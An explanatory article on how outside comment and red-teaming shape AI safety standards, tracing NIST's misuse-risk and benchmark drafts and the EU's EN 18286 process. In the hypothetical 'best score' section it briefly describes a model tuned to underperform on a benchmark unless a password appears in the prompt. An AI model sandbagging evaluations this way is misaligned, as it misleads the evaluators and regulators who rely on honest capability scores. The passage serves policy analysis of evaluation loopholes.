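# Outside criticism and red-teaming in the making of AI safety standards

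## What outside criticism of an AI safety standard consists of

An AI safety standard is a document that states what a developer or evaluator should do to keep an AI system safe or secure. Standards institutes, governments, researchers and AI companies write them. Many of them ask outsiders to look for faults in the text, usually while it is a draft. The outsiders may be anyone who chooses to write in, or a single organisation with access to confidential evidence. The work called "feedback", "review" or "red-teaming" varies a good deal, and so does what a reader can conclude from it.

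### The documents and their force

Engineers use the word "standard" narrowly. The entry *standard* in Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standardisation, also requires a recognised body, and it defines a standard as voluntary.

A standard can still have considerable legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) traces this effect to the citation, not to the standard itself, and describes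 the presumption as a shift in the burden of evidence that leaves the duty to comply in place. A company may also demonstrate compliance some other way, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out, but then it has to build the demonstration from scratch.

Government guidance comes from an agency, and nobody has to follow it, so its force is indirect. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay that predates the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI), note that the US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly implied that following best practices and independent standards may help a company show that it obeys the law. Codes of practice are similar. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) groups the EU's AI Office, in its role developing such codes, with the standards bodies because both turn abstract legal requirements into detailed specifications.

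A safety framework is a developer's own published standard, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each threshold requires. Because the company can rewrite its framework, for some years it was only a promise. *California SB 53* (2025) now legally requires developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to write, publish and comply with a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company still chooses the thresholds. The National Law Review lists the duty to write and post a framework among those already in effect. Some developers also publish a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose.

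The last item is the evaluation framework, a benchmark or set of rules for measuring what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. It has no legal force of its own, but a legal threshold may depend on it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the AI Act allows for the use of "indicators and benchmarks" in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A faulty benchmark could therefore cause a model to be misclassified under the Act.

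### Kinds of criticism

The most familiar kind of outside criticism is comment on the text of a draft standard. In a public comment period, anyone may send in written criticism before a fixed date. European standards go through a variant called the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it.

An external reviewer is a named outside body given access to the document and the evidence behind it. Its job is to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which a commenter usually cannot do.

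Red-teaming a standard means looking for ways a party could comply with its text and still cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A falsification attempt is a test that could show that a claim in the standard or evaluation is wrong. Rerunning a script and getting the same number is not a falsification attempt if nobody doubted that the script was deterministic.

"Red-teaming" needs more care than the other terms because most writing on AI uses it for something else. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from an 1812 Prussian war game, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to the US Army school at Fort Leavenworth that trains officers to challenge assumptions. In AI, the term now mostly means attacking a finished model with prompts until it produces something harmful or insecure. Majumdar and colleagues think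 this narrower use misses much of the original point, which included questioning governance structures and a design's assumptions from its conception.

Red-teaming a model produces a transcript of bad behaviour, while red-teaming a standard produces a plan that complies with every clause and defeats the standard's purpose. A model can withstand every attack even if the standard that governed its testing would have passed a much worse model. People can also red-team a standard while it is still a draft and can change. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) observes that public events for testing generative AI let people evaluate only existing systems and give them no say over those still in development.

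Yew and colleagues provide the clearest method for red-teaming a text, and they apply it to the AI Act. They list a manoeuvre only if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and is more advantageous than straightforward compliance. Lawyers call such conduct "avoision", a cross between avoidance and evasion. In one precedent that Yew and colleagues cite, the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain plants with similar qualities that were technically not "genetically modified".

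### One clause under four kinds of criticism

A hypothetical draft standard sets out a test of whether a model can help with dangerous laboratory work. The test has 200 questions, and a developer must add safeguards if its model scores 50 per cent or more. One clause reads, "The evaluator shall report the model's best score." The drafters reason, sensibly, that scores vary from run to run and a safety decision should rest on the best the model can do.

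A commenter would ask what "best" means. Suppose that the model has a 30 per cent chance of answering any given question correctly, independently each time, and that the evaluator runs the whole 200-question test ten times. The average score will be about 30 per cent. The best complete run will score near 35 per cent, because the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the highest of ten runs is typically one and a half standard deviations above the mean. But "best" might also mean taking the best answer to each question across all ten runs. The expected score is then 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would lower that last figure, perhaps by a lot. Still, the same model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on how the evaluator interprets "best". The commenter would propose a definition,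 such as the highest score among ten complete runs, with the number of runs stated.

That repair is useful but limited. The commenter has not seen any test logs, and it is unclear whether anyone would consider the objection that 50 per cent is the wrong threshold. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* finds that European standardisation typically avoids hard normative questions, and predicts that the coming standards on accuracy will leave key choices to the companies.

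Suppose a developer applies the repaired clause and writes in its risk report that the model's best score was 35 per cent, so it cannot give serious help. An external reviewer gets the logs and finds that the model refused to answer 60 of the 200 questions, and that the scoring program marked each refusal as a wrong answer. The score therefore counts refusals as inability, and a determined user might get around the refusals. Reading the clause alone would not have revealed this problem. But the reviewer depends on what the developer hands over, so it could miss an earlier run that nobody mentioned. Even a careful verdict on one developer is also weak evidence of how another will apply the same clause.

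A red-teamer would go back to the original wording and run the test once, since a single score is also the best score. This meets all three of Yew and colleagues' conditions, because it obeys the clause, defeats its purpose, and saves the cost of nine runs and possibly of the safeguards too. If the drafters had left the choice of test to the evaluator, the red-teamer would add "benchmark shopping", Yew and colleagues' term for picking tests on which the model does not look capable. A bolder developer might tune the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite research in which a password in the prompt controls how well a tuned model does on a benchmark.

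But someone looking for bad faith can overlook honest mistakes, and the refusals in the developer's logs may have been such mistakes. It is also hard to say how often anyone would use a given loophole. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such conduct had been documented under the AI Act when they wrote, so they rely on precedents from other industries. They also allow that loopholes may be inherent in written legislation. If so, a competent red-teamer will always find something, and the drafters have to decide which findings matter.

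An experimenter would test the clause's implicit claim that the reported score is close to what a motivated user could get out of the model. One group of testers follows the clause exactly. Another group gets the same model and a month to beat the first group's score by any means, including better prompts and extra software tools. Before starting, the experimenter writes down that a gap of more than ten points will count against the clause. If the second group reaches 60 per cent, the clause has failed by the standard it implies.

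A small gap would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the second group may have lacked skill and the result covers only one model and one test. The experiment would also leave open whether the 200 questions have much to do with real laboratory work. But it can measure how many points better prompting adds, which the commenter had to guess. In the simple model above, going from ten runs to a hundred raises the expected best score from about 35 to about 38 per cent. If better prompting adds twenty-five points, it affects the score much more than the number of runs, which is what the drafters have been arguing about.

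In practice, people mix these activities and use the labels loosely. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces an entry from a 2025 event at which participants red-teamed a policy plan for AI. The entrant first corrected vague definitions, which is ordinary comment, and then turned to weaknesses in the policies themselves.

### Why authors ask, and why asking can fail

Drafters ask for outside criticism partly because they do not know enough. O'Keefe and colleagues describe standard-setting as a structured way for technical experts to agree on well-tested safety measures, so that policymakers need to exercise less non-expert judgement. Drafters also share assumptions with their colleagues that an outsider may not hold. Another reason is legitimacy, since a text that companies, academics and campaigners have all argued over is some evidence of what is politically viable. Drafters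 may also hope that a legislature will later adopt the document. In the United States, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it, informal best practice often becomes a private standard first, and lawmakers then write a reference to that standard into law. A mistake that survives drafting can therefore become a legal requirement.

The same essay describes the drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the seats in standards organisations, because taking part requires time that large companies can spare and small charities often cannot. Many finished standards cost hundreds of dollars each, which discourages criticism. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has complained that AI standard-setting in Europe is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that its staff held no documents showing which organisations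 the experts came from, so its files could neither confirm nor refute the complaint. The Commission has proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to involve small firms, academics and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to examine the proposal.

Consultation can also be for show. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes "performative" unless an organisation tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes what it decides to fix and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems. They are writing about AI systems, but the point also applies to documents. A drafting body that collects 500 comments and publishes none of its decisions has shown only that it received them.

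Confidential evidence is harder to challenge, and there are often good reasons for secrecy. California's law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An outsider may then know that evidence exists and roughly why it was withheld, but can't challenge it. Letting one reviewer read the unredacted version helps, but everyone else then has to trust that reviewer.

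### Questions to put to any such exercise

The first question is who could object, which includes who was invited, what they could read, how long they had, and whether they could do more than comment. The answer can change from stage to stage. Under the EU's regulation, standards organisations must encourage consumer, environmental and social groups to participate, but only representatives of national standards bodies decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. If a harmonised standard falls short of the law, only a member state or the European Parliament can trigger the formal objection procedure.

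Comment resolution is the process of deciding whether to accept, adapt or reject each change that critics asked for. The best record lets a reader follow a single complaint from the critic's letter to the changed clause, or to a stated reason for leaving the clause alone. The law does not always require this. Under the EU regulation, standards bodies must reply within three months to comments on a draft from one another and from the Commission, but they have no such duty to answer a university or a private citizen.

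Finally, a name printed on the document may belong to someone who wrote the text, reviewed the evidence, attended a workshop or sent in a page of complaints. Some documents carry a non-endorsement statement, which says that being named does not mean a person or organisation approves of the contents. For example, an expert who told the drafters that "best score" was ambiguous, but did not persuade them, may be listed in the acknowledgements next to someone who read one chapter and liked it. A non-endorsement statement would tell readers not to assume that she approved, but they could learn that she had objected only from the comment record.

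## NIST's public drafts on misuse risk and AI evaluation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical guidance. Its AI Safety Institute invited public comment on a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) and issued a revised draft in January 2025. Both drafts and several of the comments are public, so readers can compare commenters' requests with the revised text.

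### The July 2024 draft and its critics

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. NIST took its definition of a "dual-use" foundation model from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The draft covered deliberate misuse and left problems such as bias and hallucination to other documents.

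NIST set out seven objectives, each with suggested practices. The developer would begin by listing threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what task and with which of its capabilities. It would estimate the harm each profile could lead to and set a risk threshold for each, the level of risk it considered unacceptable. Before release, it would measure the model's capabilities and have red teams attack the safeguards. It would release the model only if the remaining risk was within its own tolerance. The other objectives covered model theft, monitoring for misuse after release, and public reporting.

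The 45-day comment period ran from 26 July to 9 September 2024, according to a comment by a research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's web page announcing the revision, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Anyone could comment, but some critics could also be heard through NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which had a task force on this subject. One commenter on the draft's thresholds belonged to that task force, and a software trade association urged NIST to work more closely with it before finishing the document.

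### Thresholds

The comment on thresholds came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which shares its main title with the draft. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit organisation in Oxford, and state that the views are their own, not GovAI's. They objected to using risk thresholds to decide whether to release a model, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. They did not object to asking developers to define unacceptable risk.

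Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model contributes to a serious attack. If one group of experts puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, the threshold can't settle whether to release the model, and a developer eager to release it will find the first group more persuasive. Schuett and colleagues prefer to base the decision on capability thresholds, which a developer can test more directly. For instance, the developer might compare how well novices do at a laboratory task with and without the model, and decide beforehand what improvement would call for stronger safeguards. Risk thresholds would still help set the capability thresholds.

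The policy research organisation RAND argued in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that developers need more specific recommendations on risk thresholds, threat profiles and bounty programmes (rewards for people who report faults). Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, thought NIST's advice on setting risk thresholds was already fairly detailed, and wanted it toned down because no best practice existed.

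In the 2025 revised draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST dropped the instruction to set a risk threshold for each threat profile and did not add a new threshold. In the same practice, it now tells developers to map the capabilities they expect to the mitigations those capabilities would require. This is close to half of what Schuett and colleagues proposed, since they also wanted a threshold, fixed in advance, that a model must not cross without those mitigations.

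NIST also softened the wording about release. The 2024 draft recommended deployment only if the developer had adequately managed the misuse risk, and it listed cancellation as an option if not. In 2025 this became a recommendation to "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". Developers should still record why they judged the risk to be within their tolerance and plan concrete steps in case their mitigations prove inadequate. But a company could do all of this without ever writing down a test result that would stop a release, which is probably the first gap a critic would point out.

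NIST responded more fully to one of RAND's other two requests than to the other. It greatly expanded the material on threat profiles, adding long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. These distinguish, for example, an individual with advanced scientific training from a lone actor with little expertise. On bounties, NIST added one recommendation, to consult the norms of existing programmes.

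### Which developers should do how much

Schuett and colleagues also thought that developers would struggle to tell whether the document applied to them. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the plain technical parts of the definition, or about 120 if narrowly applicable models were excluded. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks, but that a cautious company might conclude otherwise. They proposed naming some models likely to be in scope, such as any trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some that were not, such as image-only models. Developers of models above the 10^26 threshold would have to do more, including writing a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of models below it could follow a lighter version of the document.

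In its 2025 draft, NIST accepted the principle of proportionality, allowing organisations to meet the objectives in a manner they consider proportionate to the risks of their models. It kept the executive order's definition and did not adopt the computing threshold. It also did not recommend safety cases, but it asked developers to "identify and articulate evidence" that their planned mitigations are adequate, which is one part of a safety case.

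NIST added a sentence to the scope section saying that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. This differs from the principle in the comment by Schuett and colleagues, who wanted the most capable models to receive the most scrutiny, because a small company can release a very capable model. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is closer to their view, since NIST says there that detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary when a model may advance what malicious actors can do.

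Among their smaller suggestions, they asked NIST to mention physical security as well as cybersecurity, and the 2025 draft does. They also asked for advice on monitoring AI agents after release, because misuse may not be obvious from an agent's outputs alone. NIST discusses agents in the cyber appendix but does not mention them in its practices for monitoring released models.

### Practices that nobody yet knows how to carry out

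In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, praised NIST for acknowledging that methods for measuring misuse risk were immature, but said the draft's recommendations did little to account for this. SIIA asked NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice or, where none existed, to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might be available.

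The wording mattered even though the guidance was voluntary. SIIA noted that policymakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado's AI law. A legislature could make a recommendation mandatory without realizing that nobody knew how to carry it out.

In 2024 NIST defined an objective as "an aspirational outcome". In 2025 it changed this to "a target outcome", removing the word that SIIA had wanted to see more of. But NIST conceded much of SIIA's point in a footnote to the list of objectives, where it wrote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully in the present state of the science, and that in such cases the practices may mainly serve to make progress towards them. NIST also wrote that individual recommendations may not be appropriate in every case.

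NIST did not specify which practices its general warning covers. A developer reading the practice on red-teaming, for example, cannot tell whether NIST considers the method established or only hopes it will work. If lawmakers copied one practice into a bill, they would probably leave out the footnote containing the warning. NIST adapted SIIA's request in a way that helps a careful reader of the whole document but does little about the problem SIIA had described.

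SIIA also objected that publishing details of misuse risks and safeguards could give attackers a roadmap. The 2025 draft keeps, almost word for word, the two phrases SIIA criticised as overly broad, which tell developers to share as much as they can without endangering public safety or making the safeguards ineffective. But NIST added a footnote about weighing transparency against the exposure of sensitive data, and it allows developers to show some documentation only to national security authorities.

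### Open models

The strongest complaints concerned open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The Mercatus fellow was disappointed that the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, submitted the most detailed criticism, though it noted that its comment did not necessarily reflect any particular member's views.

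The Alliance argued that some recommendations assumed a control that open developers give up. A company that offers its model through its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. The Alliance wanted NIST to assign such tasks to whoever was best placed to perform them, including the firms that host models and those that build applications on them. In January 2025 NIST added a section on the supply chain that describes roles for eight groups, from cloud providers to ordinary users. SIIA and GovAI's researchers had also asked for more on other actors, so any or all of these comments may have prompted the change.

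The Alliance observed that the risk of model theft is minimal when a developer intends to give the model away. NIST responded by renaming the objective, replacing "model theft" with "unauthorized access" and adding "if necessary" after it.

NIST was also asked to consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The 2024 draft had already told developers to compare a model's help with the alternatives available to a malicious actor. In 2025 NIST stated in the scope section that the whole document applies to marginal risk, and the cyber appendix includes a numerical example. If a model completely automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If existing attacks of this kind cause baseline harm B, the new total is 1.25B and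 the marginal risk is 0.25B.

NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would make it larger. The estimate of marginal risk also depends heavily on whether a new model is compared with the previous model or with a world that has no such models. If each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, the marginal risk measured from one to the next is always small, even though a long series of them may add up to a large change.

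NIST did much less to meet two requests from the open-model side. *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, by the campaign group TechFreedom, asked NIST to reissue the guidance with a clear statement of which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones. NIST left developers to work most of this out. The Alliance had also asked for a balanced account of the benefits of AI. The 2024 draft told developers to weigh a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks when setting thresholds. The nearest recommendation in 2025 is to consider the costs and benefits of the planned mitigations, which is narrower.

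Schuett and colleagues had asked for more caution here. They recognised the benefits of open models but thought developers should not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. NIST kept the warning about irreversibility and suggested offering a model through a company's servers before releasing the weights, but it did not recommend withholding any particular class of model.

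### What happened to the comments, and to the document

NIST lists five main changes on its web page: an appendix on evaluation methods, the two appendices on particular dangers, the emphasis on marginal risk, the treatment of open models, and the section on the supply chain. It thanks the contributors as a group, but does not attribute any change to a comment or explain why it declined a request. To find out what happened to a particular objection, readers have to compare the drafts, as above, and they can only guess at the reason.

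The AI Alliance says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The 2025 draft does contain many things the Alliance had asked for, which gives the claim some support. But other commenters had asked for several of the same things, and another part of the Commerce Department had endorsed the marginal-risk approach in a July 2024 report. NIST may also have planned some of the changes before it read any comments.

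Readers can infer little about endorsement from the names on these documents. The title page of each draft names the Commerce Secretary and the head of NIST, but not the commenters. Each draft has a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse the commercial equipment or software it mentions. The disclaimers relevant to outside criticism are in the critics' own letters. Readers should not take a comment headed "GovAI" or "Mercatus Center" as the organisation's position.

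NIST published the second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. Five days after publication, President Trump revoked the executive order that had defined dual-use foundation models and supplied part of the mandate for the guidance. The AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page on the second draft, last updated in February 2025, gives no date for a final version. NIST cites the text in its later draft on benchmarks, but it is safest to treat it as a draft.

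### The 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations

CAISI published that later draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST organised the advice into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who carry out evaluations.

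The request for comments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited input on any aspect of the draft and put six questions to reviewers in particular:

- How useful and important are the practices, in general or for specific uses and audiences?
- Which important practices are missing?
- Which practices are emerging and which are already established?
- What is incorrect, unclear or otherwise problematic?
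- Which other terms should the glossary define?
- When are automated benchmarks more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation?

The question about emerging practices is close to SIIA's earlier complaint. In the 2026 draft, NIST labels some individual practices as emerging, including releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour. SIIA had wanted this kind of labelling in the misuse guidance but did not get it. It is impossible to say whether its letter influenced the later document.

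A group of Princeton researchers responded on the last day of the 60-day window. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) mainly argues that an evaluator who measures only accuracy will miss whether a system is reliable. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework names "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, so the researchers could present their request as asking NIST to follow its own principles.

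Accuracy doesn't measure how consistently an agent completes the same task. For example, two AI agents might each attempt ten tasks and succeed 70 per cent of the time. Agent A always completes the same seven tasks and fails the other three, while Agent B has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task on any attempt. They get about the same score on a single run. If the evaluator repeats the test five times, A completes the same seven tasks every time. B's chance of completing a given task all five times is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so it will typically do so for only one or two of the ten.

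A pass-or-fail result with a 70 per cent success rate has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For agent A, all of this variance is between tasks, because it can do some tasks and not others. For agent B, all of it is within tasks, because success on each attempt depends on luck. Real agents fall somewhere in between. The Princeton University researchers want evaluators to report the split, because an engineer can work on A's three failures or give those tasks to a person, while B may fail on any task.

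Their proposal covers four properties: consistency of this kind, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness means coping when conditions change. They found that agents often handled a software fault well but failed when someone reworded the instructions. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety, as they use the term, is how serious the failures are, since an accuracy score counts returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a company's database as one error each.

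The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five attempts at each task and twelve measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers also used an AI system to check transcripts of a customer-service test against fixed rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which would not have shown up in the final scores. They therefore want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging the safety of agents, not only as an aid to reproducing results.

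The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they used a limited set of benchmarks. They are also recommending their own framework, which is a reason to look for independent replication but does not weaken their argument. Cost is a more practical difficulty, because five attempts at each task require roughly five times the computing of one, and NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. In its draft, NIST treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. NIST could perhaps address both concerns by requiring repeated attempts only where someone intends to rely on an agent without supervision, a distinction that the researchers' comment draws.

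The comment answers NIST's question about missing practices in detail, down to the numbered practice where each addition would go. NIST did not say in its request when it will issue a final version, so it is not yet clear which additions it will accept.

### What NIST promises its commenters

Both drafts of the misuse guidance include a notice that all comments are "subject to release" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Comments may therefore become public, but the notice does not commit NIST to publishing them. For the second draft, NIST also accepted comments through regulations.gov, the US government's website for public comments.

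The 2026 request is less open because NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback, though it warned that emails and attachments might still be subject to public disclosure. Taking part was easier, since commenters could send an email in any form, from a bulleted list to a marked-up copy of the draft. The Princeton comment is public because the researchers posted it. If a company sent NIST a private letter arguing against repeated testing, the researchers may never learn of it or have a chance to reply.

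Evaluators may be franker about their failures in private, and publishing hundreds of emails takes staff time, but keeping comments private makes it harder to check how NIST later handles them. NIST does not promise in any of these calls to reply to each comment, publish an explanation of what it accepted and rejected, or acknowledge commenters by name.

In its August 2026 notice for another document, NIST AI 200-2, the agency says that staff may use AI to summarise comments. This could help a small team to read every comment, but summaries tend to keep the themes and lose the details. For example, "Several commenters raised concerns about thresholds" would be a fair summary of the RAND and GovAI comments on the misuse guidance, but it would leave out that the two organisations wanted different things. Outsiders can't check a summary against the original comments when the agency doesn't publish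 them.

### Zero Drafts

NIST has also been trying out a procedure called Zero Drafts, in which it writes the starting text for a standard that a private body will finish. NIST first asks outsiders which topics are ready for standardisation and chooses among them. It collects ideas on the chosen topic, publishes an outline or early draft, and revises it based on the responses. It then submits the text as a proposal to a private standards organisation, whose members debate it, change it and decide whether to approve it. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and in 2026 it published a draft on documentation.

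Critics can object to NIST's drafts before anyone is very attached to the wording, and they do not need a seat on a standards committee to do so. But after NIST hands a draft to a private committee, the committee may delete a clause that a critic persuaded NIST to include, in meetings the critic cannot attend. European standards bodies have a more formal process for this later stage, with national comments and votes.

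### Whose comments change the text

Political scientists have studied the same question for binding US regulations, where agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final one. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how the rules changed. Agencies appeared to alter their rules to suit business commenters but not other kinds of organisations.

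An earlier study by Marissa Martino Golden, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), examined eleven rules from three agencies and found no undue influence by business. When commenters disagreed, agencies tended to listen most to those who supported the agency's existing position. Both studies compare texts, so they have the same problem as the comparison of NIST's drafts. When an agency makes a change that a business requested, it may have had its own reasons, or it may have been responding to a conversation that left no written comment.

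The history of the misuse guidance partly fits the 2006 finding. NIST moved towards the positions of industry and open-model groups on marginal risk, theft and the role of other companies, but declined the computing threshold and the safety cases that GovAI's researchers wanted. However, it also accepted several suggestions from researchers. A handful of comments out of more than 70 is far too small a sample to test the idea, and it includes only comments that their senders chose to make public.

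An agency that issues a binding rule generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. NIST has no comparable duty when it issues voluntary guidance, so a critic it ignores has little recourse. But NIST needs companies to adopt its advice willingly, which could make it more attentive to business than a regulator would be.

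## EN 18286: national comments on the first standard for the EU AI Act

After a European standards committee takes over a text, outsiders can still object to it in fixed rounds of comment and voting. EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first standard for the EU's AI Act to go through these rounds. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), approved it in June 2026, and it took legal effect in October.

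Article 17 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures and responsibilities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the draft standard, that "quality" here means compliance with the Act's obligations for AI providers, which surprises many people. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would use EN 18286 to work out who tests the software, how to record the results, and who tells the authorities about a serious incident. The standard would not give the provider a minimum accuracy score. Providers of most high-risk systems are allowed to check their own quality management, so a loosely worded clause could let a careless company approve inadequate procedures.

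### From working draft to formal vote

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. Experts in one of its working groups prepare a working draft and debate it until they agree. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies have twelve weeks to vote on it and send comments. The working group goes through the comments in comment resolution meetings. In the normal procedure, the national bodies then vote again, on the revised text, in what is called the formal vote.

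The second vote helps critics because it comes after the committee has responded. If the committee rejects a serious objection for a poor reason, the national bodies can still refuse the text. If they approve it, they must all adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The enquiry draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

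CEN and CENELEC set the threshold for approval in their internal regulations, and their announcements about EN 18286 do not include it. The figures here are an assumption based on the double majority that governments use in the Council of the EU, which is a reasonable model, and are not taken from the regulations. On this model, at least 55 per cent of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count.

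Suppose five countries vote. Country A has 80 million people, B has 50 million, C has 20 million, D has 10 million and E has 5 million, for a total of 165 million. If only A votes against the draft, four of the five members (80 per cent) support it. But those four have 85 million people, about 52 per cent of the total, so the draft fails. If A abstains instead, the draft passes unanimously. If only E votes against, the supporters have 97 per cent of the population, so the draft passes.

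A can therefore ask for a change in return for dropping its opposition, whereas E has to persuade the others. If E notices that a clause on incident reporting contradicts the Act, the normal procedure requires the working group to consider E's comment before the formal vote. The other countries may change their votes if the group makes the wrong decision on it.

### How an outsider reaches the committee

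Members of the public comment through a national standards body rather than by writing to JTC 21. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that anyone from a member country may comment during the enquiry, even if they do not belong to the national body.

Suppose a Slovenian group that represents job applicants reads the enquiry draft. The draft's procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights are in an annex labelled "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. The group wants them to be mandatory and writes to the Slovenian standards body, which can include the point in Slovenia's comments if it agrees. Otherwise, the objection may go no further, and readers in other countries may never learn of it.

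The group would also have to act quickly. The European enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, but the Slovenian edition of the draft is dated 1 January, three weeks before the end. ETUC's newsletter warned that some national consultations might close before the European deadline. Germany's consultation came later. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, gives a publication date of 20 February for the bilingual draft and a comment deadline of 20 April. A comment sent to DIN in March was too late for Germany's vote in the enquiry, though it could still have influenced Germany's approach to the later stages.

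DIN listed the draft at €149.80 or more. People may be able to read it without buying it, because national bodies can provide access on their own websites, but newcomers may not know where to look. In a comment below Smith's article, an interested reader who was "not part of CEN processes" asked whether the draft was available anywhere for public review.

European organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can comment on drafts without going through a national body, but only countries can vote. Smith counted 17 such organisations, including ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but this doesn't show which of ANEC's requests the committee accepted.

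About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC's newsletter lists several civil society organisations that attended, including ANEC, Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. Representatives of SaferAI, another non-profit, came as members of their national delegations, where campaigners can influence a country's vote. A task group on inclusiveness had surveyed participants about the interests they represented, but the newsletter gives neither the survey figures nor a breakdown of the 200 by employer.

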